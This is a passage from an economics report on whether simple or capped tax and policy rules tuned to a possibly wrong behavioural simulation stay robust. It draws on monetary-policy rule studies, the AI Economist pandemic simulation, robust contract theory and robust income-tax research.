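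If B's elasticity is 2, the common rate raises about half as much revenue as the separate rates do, because the error about A also raises B's rate, from 33% to 88%. Revenue from B falls from 0.15 to 0.01, while revenue from A rises only from 0.08 to 0.10.

A more responsive group B does not hold the common rate down further, because the planner's simulation predicts revenue of about 0.71 from A at a rate of 88%. No common rate could collect more than 0.15 from B, so the planner gives up nearly all of B's revenue to collect money from A that does not exist. The effect changes from dilution to spillover when B's elasticity is between 1 and 1.5. At 1, the common rate still raises slightly more than separate rates (0.34 against 0.33), but at 1.5 it raises less (0.20 against 0.27).

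The general bound on the loss is about 1.3 in all four rows of the table, because the simulation misjudges A most at a rate of about 96%, which both classes allow, and makes no error about B. This is more than twice the revenue that the planner could raise with any of these rules. With a perfect model, choosing the common rate would reduce revenue by only 2% or 3%, a small loss in this example compared with the effect of the wrong elasticity.

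Dilution can even remove an error altogether. Suppose A's true elasticity is 0.5 and B's is 0.1, but the simulation swaps them. The simulated population as a whole still responds exactly as the real one does. A common rate of 81% raises 1.04, the most any common rate can raise. Separate rates raise only 0.87, because the planner gives each group the rate meant for the other.

### Ignorance as an argument for uniform rates

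Economists have long debated a similar choice for taxes on goods. The traditional prescription, which dates to Frank Ramsey in 1927, is to put higher taxes on goods whose demand is less elastic (Reck and Slemrod 2025, *An Inverse-Ramsey Tax Rule*). A planner who follows it needs an elasticity estimate for each good, and underestimating one good's elasticity raises the tax on that good.

Stern (1990), in *Uniformity versus Selectivity in Indirect Taxation*, lists lack of the necessary information as one of five groups of arguments for a single rate on all goods. He takes most of these arguments seriously but finds the overall case unpersuasive, even for developed countries. Goods such as tobacco and petrol harm other people to different degrees, which is an immediate reason to tax them at different rates. Without such effects, a uniform rate is optimal in theory only under special conditions.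 In a model with one consumer, a wage change would have to alter demand for every taxed good by the same percentage, after compensating the consumer for the change in income.

A uniform tax removes the need to know how demand for each good responds, but it still depends on how much people work. Stern points out that raising all prices by the same percentage is equivalent to a proportional tax on labour income if people have no other income. A revenue-maximising planner with a simulated elasticity of 0.1 would therefore set a uniform sales tax of 1,000%, which leaves workers with the same purchasing power as the 91% income tax.

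A common rule also makes the composition of the population matter. Kitagawa and Tetenov show this for treatments. If the class includes a rule that treats exactly the types of people who benefit, that rule remains the best when the proportions of the types change. Otherwise, the best available rule depends on those proportions.

The same is true of taxes. Suppose the simulated elasticities are correct, at 1 for A and 0.1 for B, but the simulation gives the groups equal incomes in the absence of tax when A has 90% of the total. Separate rates of 50% and 91% are still right. The common rate should be about 55%, but the planner sets it at 78% and loses 19% of the revenue a common rate could raise. Restricting the planner to a common rate adds a source of error because the best common rate depends on the groups' shares of income as well as their elasticities.

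A designer can also combine information about the groups without forcing them to share a rate. Opocher reviews research on whether to estimate effects separately for each group or pool the data. Pooling never minimises the largest possible loss if the groups may differ without limit, but it can be the best choice if the differences are bounded. Shrinkage, which moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the average, can beat both approaches.

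Those results concern noisy data, but shrinkage would also help in both examples in the table. Suppose the planner moves each simulated elasticity halfway to the average of the two and then sets separate rates. If B's elasticity is 0.5, the planner raises 0.52, slightly more than with the common rate. If B's elasticity is 2, the planner raises 0.38, compared with 0.23 from the original separate rates and 0.11 from the common one. Shrinkage helps here because it moves the estimate for A closer to the truth. If B's elasticity were 2 and A's really were 0.1, the same adjustment would lose 17% of the attainable revenue.

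## How have simple rules tuned to one model performed in another?

Simple rules tuned to one model have usually worked well in similar models, but some have failed completely in models with different assumptions about how people behave. The longest record comes from monetary policy, where economists since the 1990s have tuned interest-rate rules to one model of the US economy and tested them in others, which stand in for reality.

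### How an interest-rate rule works

Central banks raise short-term interest rates to restrain spending and inflation, and lower them to encourage spending. The best-known simple rule, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, sets the rate from inflation and the output gap (the percentage by which output differs from the level the economy can sustain). If the inflation target is 2% and the normal interest rate is two points above inflation, the bank starts from that normal rate and adds half a point for each point of inflation above the target and half a point for each point of the output gap. When inflation is 4% and output is 1% above its sustainable level, the rate is 7.5%.

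Many rules also depend on the previous quarter's interest rate. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, use the form

i = ρi₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(r + π) + α(π − π*) + βy,

where i is the interest rate, i₋₁ is its value in the previous quarter, r is the normal rate after inflation, π is inflation over the past year, π* is the target and y is the output gap. Taylor's rule has α and β at 0.5 and ρ at zero. The coefficient ρ controls smoothing, or how closely the rate follows its own past. If ρ is 1, the bank adjusts the rate from its last level, so the rate keeps rising for as long as inflation stays above the target.

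Tuning such a rule is much like searching for a flat tax rate. A computer solves the model with trial coefficients, calculates how much inflation and output would fluctuate, and changes the coefficients until a weighted sum of the two variances stops falling. Levin and colleagues also limited how much the interest rate could vary.

### Four similar models

The researchers used four models of the US economy, ranging from a small one with a single equation for total spending to the Federal Reserve's large staff model. All four assume that people know the rule and form rational expectations. They tuned two rules with ρ set to 1 to the staff model and ran them in the other three. In two of those models, the weighted sum of variances was at most 5% higher than under the best three-coefficient rule with the same interest-rate volatility. In the third, the Fuhrer-Moore model, it was 16% higher for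 one rule and 29% higher for the other.

Rules with more coefficients transferred less well. Levin and colleagues tuned 12-coefficient rules, which respond separately to consumption, fixed investment, inventories and government spending, to a small model called MSR. The rules made output and inflation slightly steadier in MSR. In Taylor's multi-country model, they did much worse than the best three-coefficient rules, because the extra coefficients had fitted details of MSR that the other model did not share.

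This is the strongest evidence for restricting the class of rules, though the paper's abstract overstates it. According to the abstract, complicated rules typically perform poorly in other models. But the 12-coefficient rules came fairly close to the best simple ones in the Federal Reserve's staff model, as did similar eight-coefficient rules in the Fuhrer-Moore model. The comparison is also uneven, because the simple rules came from the staff model and the complicated ones from MSR.

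A simple rule performs almost as well as a more complex one when the model is right. Williams (1999), in *Simple Rules for Monetary Policy*, found that making a three-coefficient rule more complex brought only trivial improvements in the Federal Reserve's model. Taylor and Williams (2010), in their survey *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, conclude that simple rules are often more robust than fully optimal ones.

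A rule with few coefficients could still perform badly in another model. Levin and colleagues also tested a three-coefficient rule tuned to a fifth model, by Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford. The rule has a ρ of 1.3 and hardly responds to output. In the Fuhrer-Moore model, it produced a standard deviation of the output gap of 21 points, compared with 2.7 under Taylor's rule. Inflation also varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points compared with 2.6.

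The rules from the staff model transferred well partly because similar policies work best in all four models. The best value of ρ was between 0.84 and 1.1 in each.

### Three models further apart

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, repeated the test with three models that differ more from one another. Inflation and spending depend on what people expect to happen in the forward-looking model, and only on the past in the backward-looking model. The third model mixes the two.

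The policymaker's loss is the variance of inflation, plus λ times the variance of the output gap, plus φ times the variance of changes in the interest rate. In the next table, λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, and each figure is the percentage by which a rule's loss exceeds the lowest attainable loss in the model where it runs. For comparison, the actual loss in the US was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams regard an excess of 25% or even 50% as satisfactory and anything much above 100% as unacceptable.

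| Three-coefficient rule | ρ | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Tuned to the mixed model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Tuned to the backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Tuned to all three | 0.6 | 26% | 15% | 12% |

The rule with a ρ of 1.5 makes the backward-looking economy unstable. Under this rule, an interest rate one point above normal would rise to 1.5 points above normal in the next quarter and 2.25 in the one after, even if inflation and output were already back on target. In the forward-looking model, people foresee these increases and cut their spending at once, so the bank rarely has to carry them out. In the backward-looking model, nobody reacts to future rates, and a rate change takes several years to have its full effect. The bank therefore raises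 the rate for too long, then cuts it for too long, and the swings in the economy grow without limit.

Rules with a ρ of 1, which had transferred well among the earlier four models, are typically unstable in this model too. Thomas Sargent had already suggested that the earlier results were comforting mainly because the models were so similar.

### Did simplicity help?

Levin and Williams also calculated the best rule of any form for each model. The next table shows the effect of restricting a rule's form by comparing how these rules and the three-coefficient rules performed in models they were not tuned to, with the same weights as before.

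| Tuned to | Run in | Excess loss, best rule of any form | Excess loss, three coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | Mixed | 84% | 48% |
| Forward-looking | Backward-looking | unstable | unstable |
| Mixed | Forward-looking | 144% | 24% |
| Mixed | Backward-looking | 68% | 581% |
| Backward-looking | Forward-looking | 49% | 50% |
| Backward-looking | Mixed | 32% | 32% |

The restriction helped in two cases, hardly mattered in three, and made a tolerable result disastrous in the sixth. That failure does not depend on the weights chosen. Levin and Williams tried 12 combinations of the weights λ and φ. In all eight where at least one of the two rules was stable in the backward-looking model, the three-coefficient rule from the mixed model did worse there than the unrestricted rule. They conclude that the simple rules have "essentially the same lack of robustness" as the unrestricted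 ones.

Levin and Williams tested even simpler rules, with no smoothing (ρ fixed at zero), and these did worse in the forward-looking and mixed models. The excess loss of the rule tuned to the forward-looking model rose from 48% to 118% in the mixed model, and that of the rule tuned to the mixed model rose from 24% to 54% in the forward-looking model.

Tuning a rule to all three models at once helped more than changing the number of coefficients. With three coefficients, the average loss across the models was 17% above the lowest attainable. Adding three more coefficients left that gap at 17%, while removing smoothing raised it to 30%.

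A rule can also be simple without being tuned to any model. Brock, Durlauf and colleagues (2007), in *Simple versus optimal rules as guides to policy*, define a simple rule as a summary of policymakers' and economists' intuition about how a central bank should react to disturbances. They compare such rules with the optimal rule for a particular model, and find that the case for the optimal rule can fail when nobody knows which of several models is true. This supports simple rules whose numbers come from broad experience, which differ from simple rules whose numbers an optimiser has chosen in a single simulation.

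### Fault tolerance

Levin and Williams explain their results with an idea from engineering. A model is fault tolerant if the loss rises only slowly as a coefficient moves away from its best value, which means that the loss curve has little curvature. For a rule with one coefficient θ and a best value θ*, the loss near the best value is approximately

L(θ) = L(θ*) + ½L″(θ*)(θ − θ*)²,

where L″ is the curvature. Doubling the error in θ quadruples the extra loss, and so does quadrupling the curvature.

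Even when two models have very different best coefficients, one value can therefore work well in both, but only if at least one model has a flat loss curve. In the example above, the forward-looking model's best ρ is about 1.5, but reducing ρ raises its loss only slightly. The backward-looking model performs much worse once ρ exceeds about 0.75. A ρ of 0.6 works well in both.

The curves depend on the policymaker's goals. For each of the three positive weights Levin and Williams gave output, the rule tuned to all three models had an average loss 14% to 24% above the minimum attainable, and its loss in any one model was at most 35% above that model's minimum. When only inflation and interest-rate changes counted, the average excess was 57% to 75%, and the excess in the forward-looking model was 115% to 173%.

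In the inflation-only case, the models' best rules differ in β, the response to output. In the backward-looking model, the bank can lower inflation only by lowering output, so it needs to respond strongly to the output gap. In the other two models, expectations also bring inflation down, and the best β is close to zero. If output stability also has value, the curves are flatter because a mistake in one direction brings a partial benefit. For example, a bank that responds too strongly to inflation makes output less stable but inflation more stable.

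The same pattern appeared when Levin and Williams ran the compromise rules in five other models, including the four that Levin and colleagues used in 1998. Losses were 3% to 68% above the lowest attainable when output had a positive weight, and 26% to 200% above it when output had no weight.

### Errors close to one model and errors between models

Testing a rule against small errors in its own model can give false reassurance. Levin and Williams discuss an earlier study in which Marc Giannoni looked for a rule that would still perform well if the forward-looking model's estimated parameters were somewhat wrong. The rule he found involved even more smoothing than that model's optimal rule. This protected it better against the errors he considered, but such rules are unstable in the backward-looking model. The statistical uncertainty within one model was small compared with the differences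 between models.

The best coefficients can differ just as much between models fitted to the same data. In *All models are wrong but all can be useful*, Deák, Levine and colleagues (2025) estimated three models on the same seven US data series from 1966 to 2017. One has no financial frictions (obstacles to lending and borrowing), one has them between households and banks, and one has them between banks and the firms they lend to. The researchers then found the best version of the same form of rule for each model.

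| Model | Smoothing | Response to inflation |
|---|---|---|
| No financial frictions | 0.003 | 8.4 |
| Frictions between households and banks | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Frictions between banks and firms | 0.83 | 2.9 |

Deák and colleagues designed a rule for all three models by weighting each according to how well it had forecast the economy. The model without frictions received a weight of 63%, and the one with frictions between households and banks received 37%. The third received none, although its forecasts had improved markedly during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Weighting models by their forecasting record may therefore exclude one that becomes useful in unusual years.

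### The AI Economist's pandemic policies

Trott and colleagues tested how AI-designed rules performed when the simulated behaviour contained errors. They simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Each state chose one of ten levels of restrictions on public life, while the federal government chose a daily payment of up to $55 per person. Tighter restrictions reduced infections but raised unemployment.

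The researchers restricted the policies to a log-linear form. To score each level of restrictions, the program multiplies each observation, such as the number of infected people, by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The weights are the same for every state, but each state has its own constant for each level. States could change their restrictions at most once every 28 days, and the federal government could change its payments every 90 days. The form is easy to inspect but has many parameters, including 510 state constants.

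In the original simulator, the AI policies raised the federal government's measure of welfare by 4.7% over the policies governments had actually followed. Trott and colleagues then changed how strongly infections responded to restrictions, by up to 15% in either direction, and how strongly unemployment responded, by up to 50%. They did not retrain the policies. The AI policies still did better than the real ones in most cases, but the advantage disappeared when both responses were far from their original values.

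This result does not show that the log-linear form made the policies robust, because the researchers did not run an unrestricted policy through the same test. The changes were also fairly small. A flat tax would pass a similar test. If a planner assumes an elasticity of 0.5, the tax loses only about 3% of the attainable revenue when the true elasticity is 50% higher, and about 5% when it is 50% lower. The test also left the structure of the simulator unchanged, and in that simulator infections never cross state borders. On data from early 2021, which the researchers had not used for fitting, the simulator explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths.

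The restricted log-linear form also did not determine the size of the subsidy. Under the original objective, federal payments averaged about $35 billion in total, compared with $630 billion in reality. With the same form, payments rose to $4.4 trillion when Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight the federal government put on health relative to the economy. This rise came from a change of goals rather than an error about behaviour.

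### What carries over to tax rates

Interest-rate rules and the pandemic policies respond to new information. If inflation turns out higher than the model predicted, the central bank raises the rate further the next quarter, which corrects part of the model's error. A flat tax of 91% stays at 91% even if earnings collapse, unless someone changes it. The good results for feedback rules are therefore weaker evidence that a fixed tax or subsidy would perform well. The most dramatic failures are also less relevant, because a fixed tax rate cannot cause the growing swings that an unstable interest-rate rule can.

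The finding that simple rules transfer between similar models applies to taxes only if the simulators use roughly similar elasticities. A flat tax is a simple rule, but its rate would still be 91% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 50% with an elasticity of 1.

Fault tolerance also applies to a flat tax, because its revenue changes little near the peak. Revenue falls faster above the peak than below it. With a true elasticity of 0.5, a rate 24 percentage points too low loses 16% of the attainable revenue, while one 24 points too high loses 29%.

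The benefit of a broader objective may not carry over. Suppose the planner also counts taxpayers' losses, weighting each dollar lost half as much as a dollar of grants (g = 0.5), and again uses an elasticity of 0.1 when the true one is 0.5. It sets the tax rate at 83% instead of 50%. If people value each extra dollar equally, this loses nearly four fifths of the welfare gain that the best flat tax would achieve over no tax. A planner concerned only with revenue loses 29% of its attainable gain from the same error.

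## Do robustness arguments for simple rules also settle the rate?

Robustness arguments can justify the form of a simple rule, but its rate still depends on what the designer believes about behaviour. The best-known argument shows that letting people keep a fixed share of what they produce gives the best guarantee when some of their options are unknown to the designer. The size of that share depends on the options the designer thinks people have, so a wrong simulation can still produce an extreme rate.

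### Why a fixed share gives the best guarantee

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) studies a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent according to output but cannot observe the work. Each action the agent can take has a cost to the agent and leads to some average output. The principal knows some of these actions but cannot say how likely it is that others exist, so she judges each contract by its worst result over every set of actions that includes the known ones. Both sides care only about average amounts of money, and the agent's pay can never be negative. Carroll proves that the contract with the best worst-case result is linear, paying a fixed share of output. If the principal is a government, the worker keeps that share and pays the rest as a flat tax.

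Suppose the agent receives a third of output, and a known action would leave him 400 after costs. Whatever other actions he discovers, he will not choose one that leaves him less than 400. The principal receives twice what the agent is paid, so she is sure of at least 800.

A bonus weakens this link. Suppose the known action costs the agent 25 and produces 50 or 150 with equal probability. A half share of output leaves him 25 on average, and so does a bonus of 100 paid only when output reaches 150. Under the half share, the principal always receives as much as the agent, so she is sure of at least 25 on average. Under the bonus, he might discover a free gamble that produces 150 with a probability slightly above one in four, and nothing otherwise. He would take it, and the principal would earn only about 12.5 on average.

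Carroll's proof extends this comparison to every contract. On a graph of pay against output, the principal's worst case lies on a straight line that is never below the contract. A new contract that follows this line pays the agent at least as much at every output, so the minimum he can secure does not fall. It also ties the principal's income to the agent's at least as closely as the old contract did in its worst case. If the line includes a fixed payment, the principal can drop that payment without changing the agent's incentives.

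The result holds with only one unknown action, but that action must be able to take almost any form. If the principal knew every action, or feared only small variations on the known ones, some other contract would generally be better. She could also do better by selling the agent the whole business for a fixed price, if he could pay in advance. Carroll adds that the model does not suit cases where the agent might gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as keeping all the output for himself. A tax authority that fears large-scale evasion is in a similar position.

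### How the known action determines the share

Suppose there is one known action, with average output Y and cost c, and the agent receives a share a. The action leaves him aY − c, so his pay from whatever he chooses is at least that much. The principal receives (1 − a)/a dollars for every dollar he is paid, which guarantees her

(1 − a)(aY − c)/a = Y + c − aY − c/a.

A larger share gives away more output, but it also makes the agent less willing to switch to an action that produces little. The two effects balance when c/a² = Y, so the best share is

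a = √(c/Y),

and the guarantee is (√Y − √c)². With Y = 100 and c = 25, the agent keeps half, the implied tax is 50% and the principal is sure of 25.

If a simulation wrongly estimates the cost at 1, the formula sets the agent's share at 10%, which implies a tax of 90%, and puts the principal's guaranteed payoff at 81. But the known action then pays the agent 10 and costs him 25, so he will not take it. If he can do nothing at no cost, the principal's true guarantee is zero.

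| Cost in the simulation (true cost 25) | Implied tax | Promised guarantee | True guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 64 | 0 |
| 9 | 70% | 49 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 60% | 36 | 22.5 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 30% | 9 | 19.3 |
| 81 | 10% | 1 | 7.2 |

The guarantee disappears at a tax of 75%, because the worker then keeps 25, just enough to cover the cost. The planner sets this tax if its simulation understates the cost by a factor of four. Overstating the cost is safer in this example, since even a simulated cost of 81 leaves part of the guarantee.

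The formula contains no elasticity, but one enters when the worker can choose how much to earn. If the elasticity e is constant and the worker's wealth does not affect his choice, the cost c of earning Y is a fraction e/(1 + e) of his take-home pay aY. Substituting this into a = √(c/Y) gives a = e/(1 + e), which implies a tax rate of 1/(1 + e).

This is also the rate that maximises ordinary revenue, because in this case the guarantee at any rate equals ordinary revenue divided by 1 + e. A planner that guards against every unknown option but takes an elasticity of 0.1 from its simulation therefore still sets a 91% tax.

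Even with a correct cost, no single share is best if the principal can choose the contract at random. Carroll suspected this but left the question open. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that whenever the best linear contract pays the agent a positive share, some lottery over linear contracts has a strictly better guarantee.

In the example with Y = 100 and c = 25, the principal could offer a 40% share with probability 4/7 and a 60% share with probability 3/7. If the agent's options do not depend on the draw, this guarantees the principal 30 on average instead of 25, because an unknown action that does the most damage under one share does less under the other. The 50% share is therefore the best choice only if random shares are ruled out, though few governments would set a tax at random.

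### When workers differ

Carroll's principal faces one agent, but a tax applies to people with very different earning power. Vairo (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, extends the model to a government that values both revenue and workers' welfare. The government knows some of the ways each type of worker can earn money and worries that there are others. Vairo proves that some progressive tax (one whose marginal rate never falls as income rises) always does at least as well in the worst case as any other tax. A flat tax only just meets this definition, since its marginal rate is constant.

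Falling marginal rates reward gambling with income. Suppose a tax takes 50% of the first $50,000 and 10% of anything above it. A worker with a safe $50,000 pays $25,000 and keeps $25,000. If the worker instead takes an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, average income is still $50,000, but the worker pays $15,000 on average and keeps $35,000. A government that does not know which gambles are available to workers has to allow for the possibility that this is one of them.

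If all workers had the same options, Carroll's argument would again lead to a flat tax. When their options differ, the government would like to tax the most productive workers at a higher rate, and a marginal rate that rises with income partly achieves this.

In one of Vairo's examples, a quarter of workers have four times the earning power of the rest, and everyone has an elasticity of 1. A dollar is worth 2 to the government if a low earner has it and nothing if a high earner does. If a dollar of revenue is worth 1.5, the same as a dollar split evenly among all workers, Vairo's formulas give a best flat rate of 37%. The best schedule overall takes nothing up to the low earners' income and 44% of anything above it. The flat tax achieves only about 65% of the two-rate schedule's guaranteed gain over having no tax. If the government values a dollar of revenue at more than about 5, the flat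 tax is again the best.

Part of Vairo's argument requires no estimate of behaviour. A government can use a fixed recipe to smooth any schedule with falling marginal rates into a progressive one, and be sure that neither welfare nor revenue falls in the worst case. The recipe leaves every flat tax unchanged, whether its rate is 30% or 91%.

To choose a rate, the government has to know how burdensome workers find the options it knows about. Vairo shows that if the burden of working approaches zero for top earners, and the government cares less about them than about others, their marginal rate approaches 100%. A simulation that understates this burden would therefore push the top rate towards 100% under a robust tax, as it would under an ordinary one. Carroll's and Vairo's guarantees hold even if the model omits some of the workers' options, but only if it describes the others correctly.

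### One rate for two possible elasticities

A designer who doubts the elasticity can test each rate on several simulated populations. Suppose the elasticity is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, and people would earn the same without tax in both cases. The government can choose only one flat rate and wants to raise as much revenue as possible.

It could insert the mean elasticity, 0.55, into the usual formula. It could maximise expected revenue, which is the average over the two cases. It could apply the worst-case criterion and maximise revenue in the less favourable case. Or it could minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap in each case between the most revenue any flat rate could raise and the revenue the chosen rate raises. The table gives revenue as a share of what people would earn without tax.

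| Method | Flat rate | Revenue if the elasticity is 0.1 | Revenue if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean elasticity | 65% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Highest expected revenue | 78% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 75% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Best worst case | 50% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The highest expected revenue requires a higher rate than the mean elasticity suggests, because the two cases do not matter equally once people are taxed. If Z₁ and Z₂ are average earnings in the two cases at rate t, expected revenue peaks where

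t/(1 − t) = (Z₁ + Z₂)/(e₁Z₁ + e₂Z₂).

The formula therefore uses an average elasticity weighted by earnings. At a 78% tax rate, people with an elasticity of 0.1 earn 86% of what they would earn without the tax, while those with an elasticity of 1 earn only 22%. The weighted average is about 0.28, roughly half the simple mean.

The rate that maximises worst-case revenue is 50%, because the population with an elasticity of 1 pays less at every rate and is therefore always the worst case. If the elasticity turns out to be 0.1, a 50% rate raises about 35% less than the maximum attainable revenue.

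Charles Manski has proposed that governments unable to assign credible probabilities should minimise their largest regret, which here is the revenue lost by not setting the best rate. A rate of 75% does this. The regret is then about 6% of untaxed income in both cases, which is a quarter of the attainable revenue in one case and less than a tenth in the other. A government that minimised the largest percentage loss instead would choose 69%, so a government using Manski's criterion must still decide how to measure losses.

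### Matching incomes at today's tax

Governments observe what people earn under the current tax, not what they would earn without one. If average earnings are $50,000 at a 30% tax whether the elasticity is 1 or 0.1, people would earn 43% more without the tax in the first case and only 4% more in the second. The more responsive population therefore counts for more in expected revenue at every rate, and the best rate falls from 78% to 73%.

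| Method | Equal incomes without tax | Equal incomes at a 30% tax | Equal incomes at an 85% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean elasticity | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Highest expected revenue | 78% | 73% | 57% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Best worst case | 50% | 50% | 85% |

In this example, averaging over the two cases raises the rate above 65% if today's tax is below 65%, and lowers it below 65% if today's tax is higher. The worst-case criterion instead keeps today's rate when that rate is 85%, because cutting it would lower revenue if people hardly respond, and raising it would lower revenue if they respond strongly.

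A tax rate with a higher expected return can also leave people worse off than they are today. Consider elasticities of 0.1 and 1, with incomes the same in both cases at a 30% tax. A 73% tax pays for a grant of about $33,200 if the elasticity is 0.1. If it is 1, the grant is about $14,100, less than the $15,000 people receive today. A 50% tax would raise the grant in both cases, to $24,200 or $17,900.

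### Averaging over economists' beliefs

Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020), in *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*, apply the expected-value approach to US income tax. Economists usually calculate the best policy from one set of estimates, then check how much it changes under a few others. Lockwood and colleagues object that these checks rarely change the recommendation. They propose giving each possible elasticity a probability and choosing the tax with the highest expected welfare.

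The researchers drew on published estimates and a pilot survey of nine public finance economists for the probabilities. They asked the economists how taxable income would respond over at least 30 years to a change of more than five percentage points in marginal rates. Each economist divided the probability among six ranges. For the main calculation, the researchers averaged the answers and used six elasticities, from 0.1 to 2.5.

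Lockwood and colleagues inferred people's earning power separately for each elasticity, so that every version of the model matched US incomes under the current tax system. As the two-case example would suggest, the tax that allowed for uncertainty was more progressive than the one based on the average elasticity. They report that top marginal rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. They explain in a note that the increase depends on the current rate being below the best one. If it were above, the government would cut the tax, people would then earn more in the high-elasticity cases, and those cases would carry more weight.

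The larger increase assumes that the government only has to balance its budget on average across the possible elasticities. Lockwood and colleagues estimate the expected gain in that case at 0.7% of consumption, or $138 billion a year. If the budget must balance whatever the elasticity is, a high elasticity means that a high tax raises little and grants are smaller, so an extra dollar is worth more to people just when revenue is low. The increase in top rates is then about 5 points and the expected gain is $37 billion. If the elasticity proves very high, welfare can be lower than under the tax based on the average estimate.

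Nine economists are a small sample, and the researchers say their analysis includes only a small part of the uncertainty a real government faces. Averaging also requires the government to trust the probabilities. If the probabilities come from simulations that all understate people's response, the average will understate it too.

### Guarding against the wrong distribution

*Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity* (Bhandari, Borovička and Yao, 2025) uses a worst-case criterion and reaches the opposite conclusion about top rates. The government in its model knows how each person responds to tax but may be wrong about how many people have high earning power. It considers every distribution of earning power that is statistically close to its estimate and chooses the tax schedule with the best worst-case outcome.

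The usual argument for a high top rate relies on a thick tail of very high incomes, meaning that above any income threshold there are enough rich people for a higher marginal rate to raise more revenue than it loses by discouraging those at the threshold. But in the worst case, the people who pay the most tax are scarcer than the estimate suggests. If the government gives no welfare weight to people at the top, the worst case multiplies their number at each income by a factor proportional to exp(−kT), where T is the tax they pay and k increases with the government's doubt about the estimate. Under any positive top rate, T grows without limit as income rises, so the tail becomes too thin to justify that rate.

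The best marginal rate therefore falls towards zero at the very top, no matter how small the doubt, but it falls slowly. In the main version of the model, a tenfold increase in income eventually cuts the rate by about two thirds.

Bhandari and colleagues chose a realistic amount of doubt by measuring how far the US income distribution had shifted within five-year periods between 1966 and 2015. They used the smallest shift as a cautious estimate. With doubt set to zero, the best marginal rate is above 68% for people with 20 times the average income and approaches 71% at the top. With this amount of doubt, it peaks at 57.5% for people with 7.5 times the average and falls to about 40% at 100 times the average. Rates on below-average incomes hardly change, but transfers to the poorest households fall by just over 8%.

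The limit of zero depends on how the researchers measure closeness between distributions. Under another measure, which keeps the worst-case tail thick, the top rate levels off at just under 60%. Under both measures, the top rate is lower than a government without doubts would choose, so that conclusion is firmer than the limit of zero.

Bhandari and colleagues also considered doubts about elasticities. They started from the answers to the survey by Lockwood and colleagues and assumed that elasticity was unrelated to earning power. In the worst case, the highest earners respond the most. They limited the government's doubt so that worst-case elasticities at incomes of about $5 million matched estimates of 2.6 to 3.0 from a study of Californian taxpayers. The best marginal rate fell to 37% at 20 times average income and 24% at 100 times, and approached 14% at the very top. If the government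 had no doubts about elasticities, the rate would have approached about 66.5%.

These figures assume that, with no tax, people would make the same choices whatever their elasticity. When Bhandari and colleagues instead assumed the same choices at a flat tax of 35%, the top rate approached 35% rather than 14%. The government fears that top earners respond strongly if the rate is above 35% and that they hardly respond if it is below. This pulls the chosen rate toward the current one, as in the two-case example with an 85% tax.

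### Why the recommendations differ

Lockwood and colleagues replace one known elasticity with a range of values whose probabilities they trust. Bhandari and colleagues start with such a range but doubt the probabilities. In their model, which includes both steps, introducing the range raised the top rate, and doubting the probabilities lowered it by more. Similarly, in the two-case example with equal untaxed incomes, averaging over the two cases raises the rate from 65% to 78%, while the worst-case criterion lowers it to 50%.

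Two worst-case arguments can also support different tax schedules. Vairo's best tax never has a falling marginal rate, whereas the best marginal rate in Bhandari and colleagues' model falls at the top of the income distribution. Vairo's government fears that workers have unknown ways to gamble with their income, which falling rates would encourage. Bhandari and colleagues leave out such gambles and fear that high earners are scarce or very responsive. A planner told to be robust would therefore need to know which errors to expect before choosing between these schedules.

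Even for a flat tax, the result depends on which possible errors the designer tests. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, and a designer whose simulation gives 0.1 also tests 0.05 and 0.15. If untaxed income is the same at each elasticity, the rate that maximizes worst-case revenue is 87%. It loses 18% of the attainable revenue, compared with 29% at the original 91% rate. The tax is still extreme because every elasticity tested is too low.

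## Do limits on the rate protect better than limits on the form?

When simulated people respond too weakly to incentives, a limit on the rate usually protects better than a limit on the form of the rule, because it rules out the extreme rates at which the simulation is most wrong. A flat tax could still be set at 90%, for example, unless rates were capped at 70%. A government can also apply the cap to each bracket of a complicated schedule.

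### What a 70% cap does

The planner in the revenue example uses a simulated elasticity of 0.1 and sets a 91% tax. With the cap, the planner sets a 70% tax, because simulated revenue is still rising at that rate. If the true elasticity is 1, the cap raises true revenue from 0.083 to 0.21 of what people would earn without tax, out of a possible 0.25. If the true elasticity is 0.1, the cap reduces revenue by about 13%, from 0.715 to 0.62.

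In the opening example, where the true elasticity is 0.5, the cap cuts the realised loss from $6,600 per person to about $90. It also lowers the theoretical bound on that loss from $52,900 to about $18,500, because the simulation overstates the grant by at most $9,200 at rates up to 70%.

A cap does not help when the planner overestimates the elasticity. If the simulated elasticity is 1 and the true one is 0.1, the planner chooses a rate of 50%, which is below the cap. Only a floor would help, and a floor of 60% would raise revenue from 0.47 to 0.55.

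The earlier two-group example allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of limit. The simulation uses an elasticity of 0.1 for group A, whose true elasticity is 1, and the correct elasticity for group B. The table shows the true revenue with and without a 70% cap.

| B's elasticity | Common rate, no cap | Separate rates, no cap | Common rate, 70% cap | Separate rates, 70% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
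| 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.231 | 0.273 | 0.358 |

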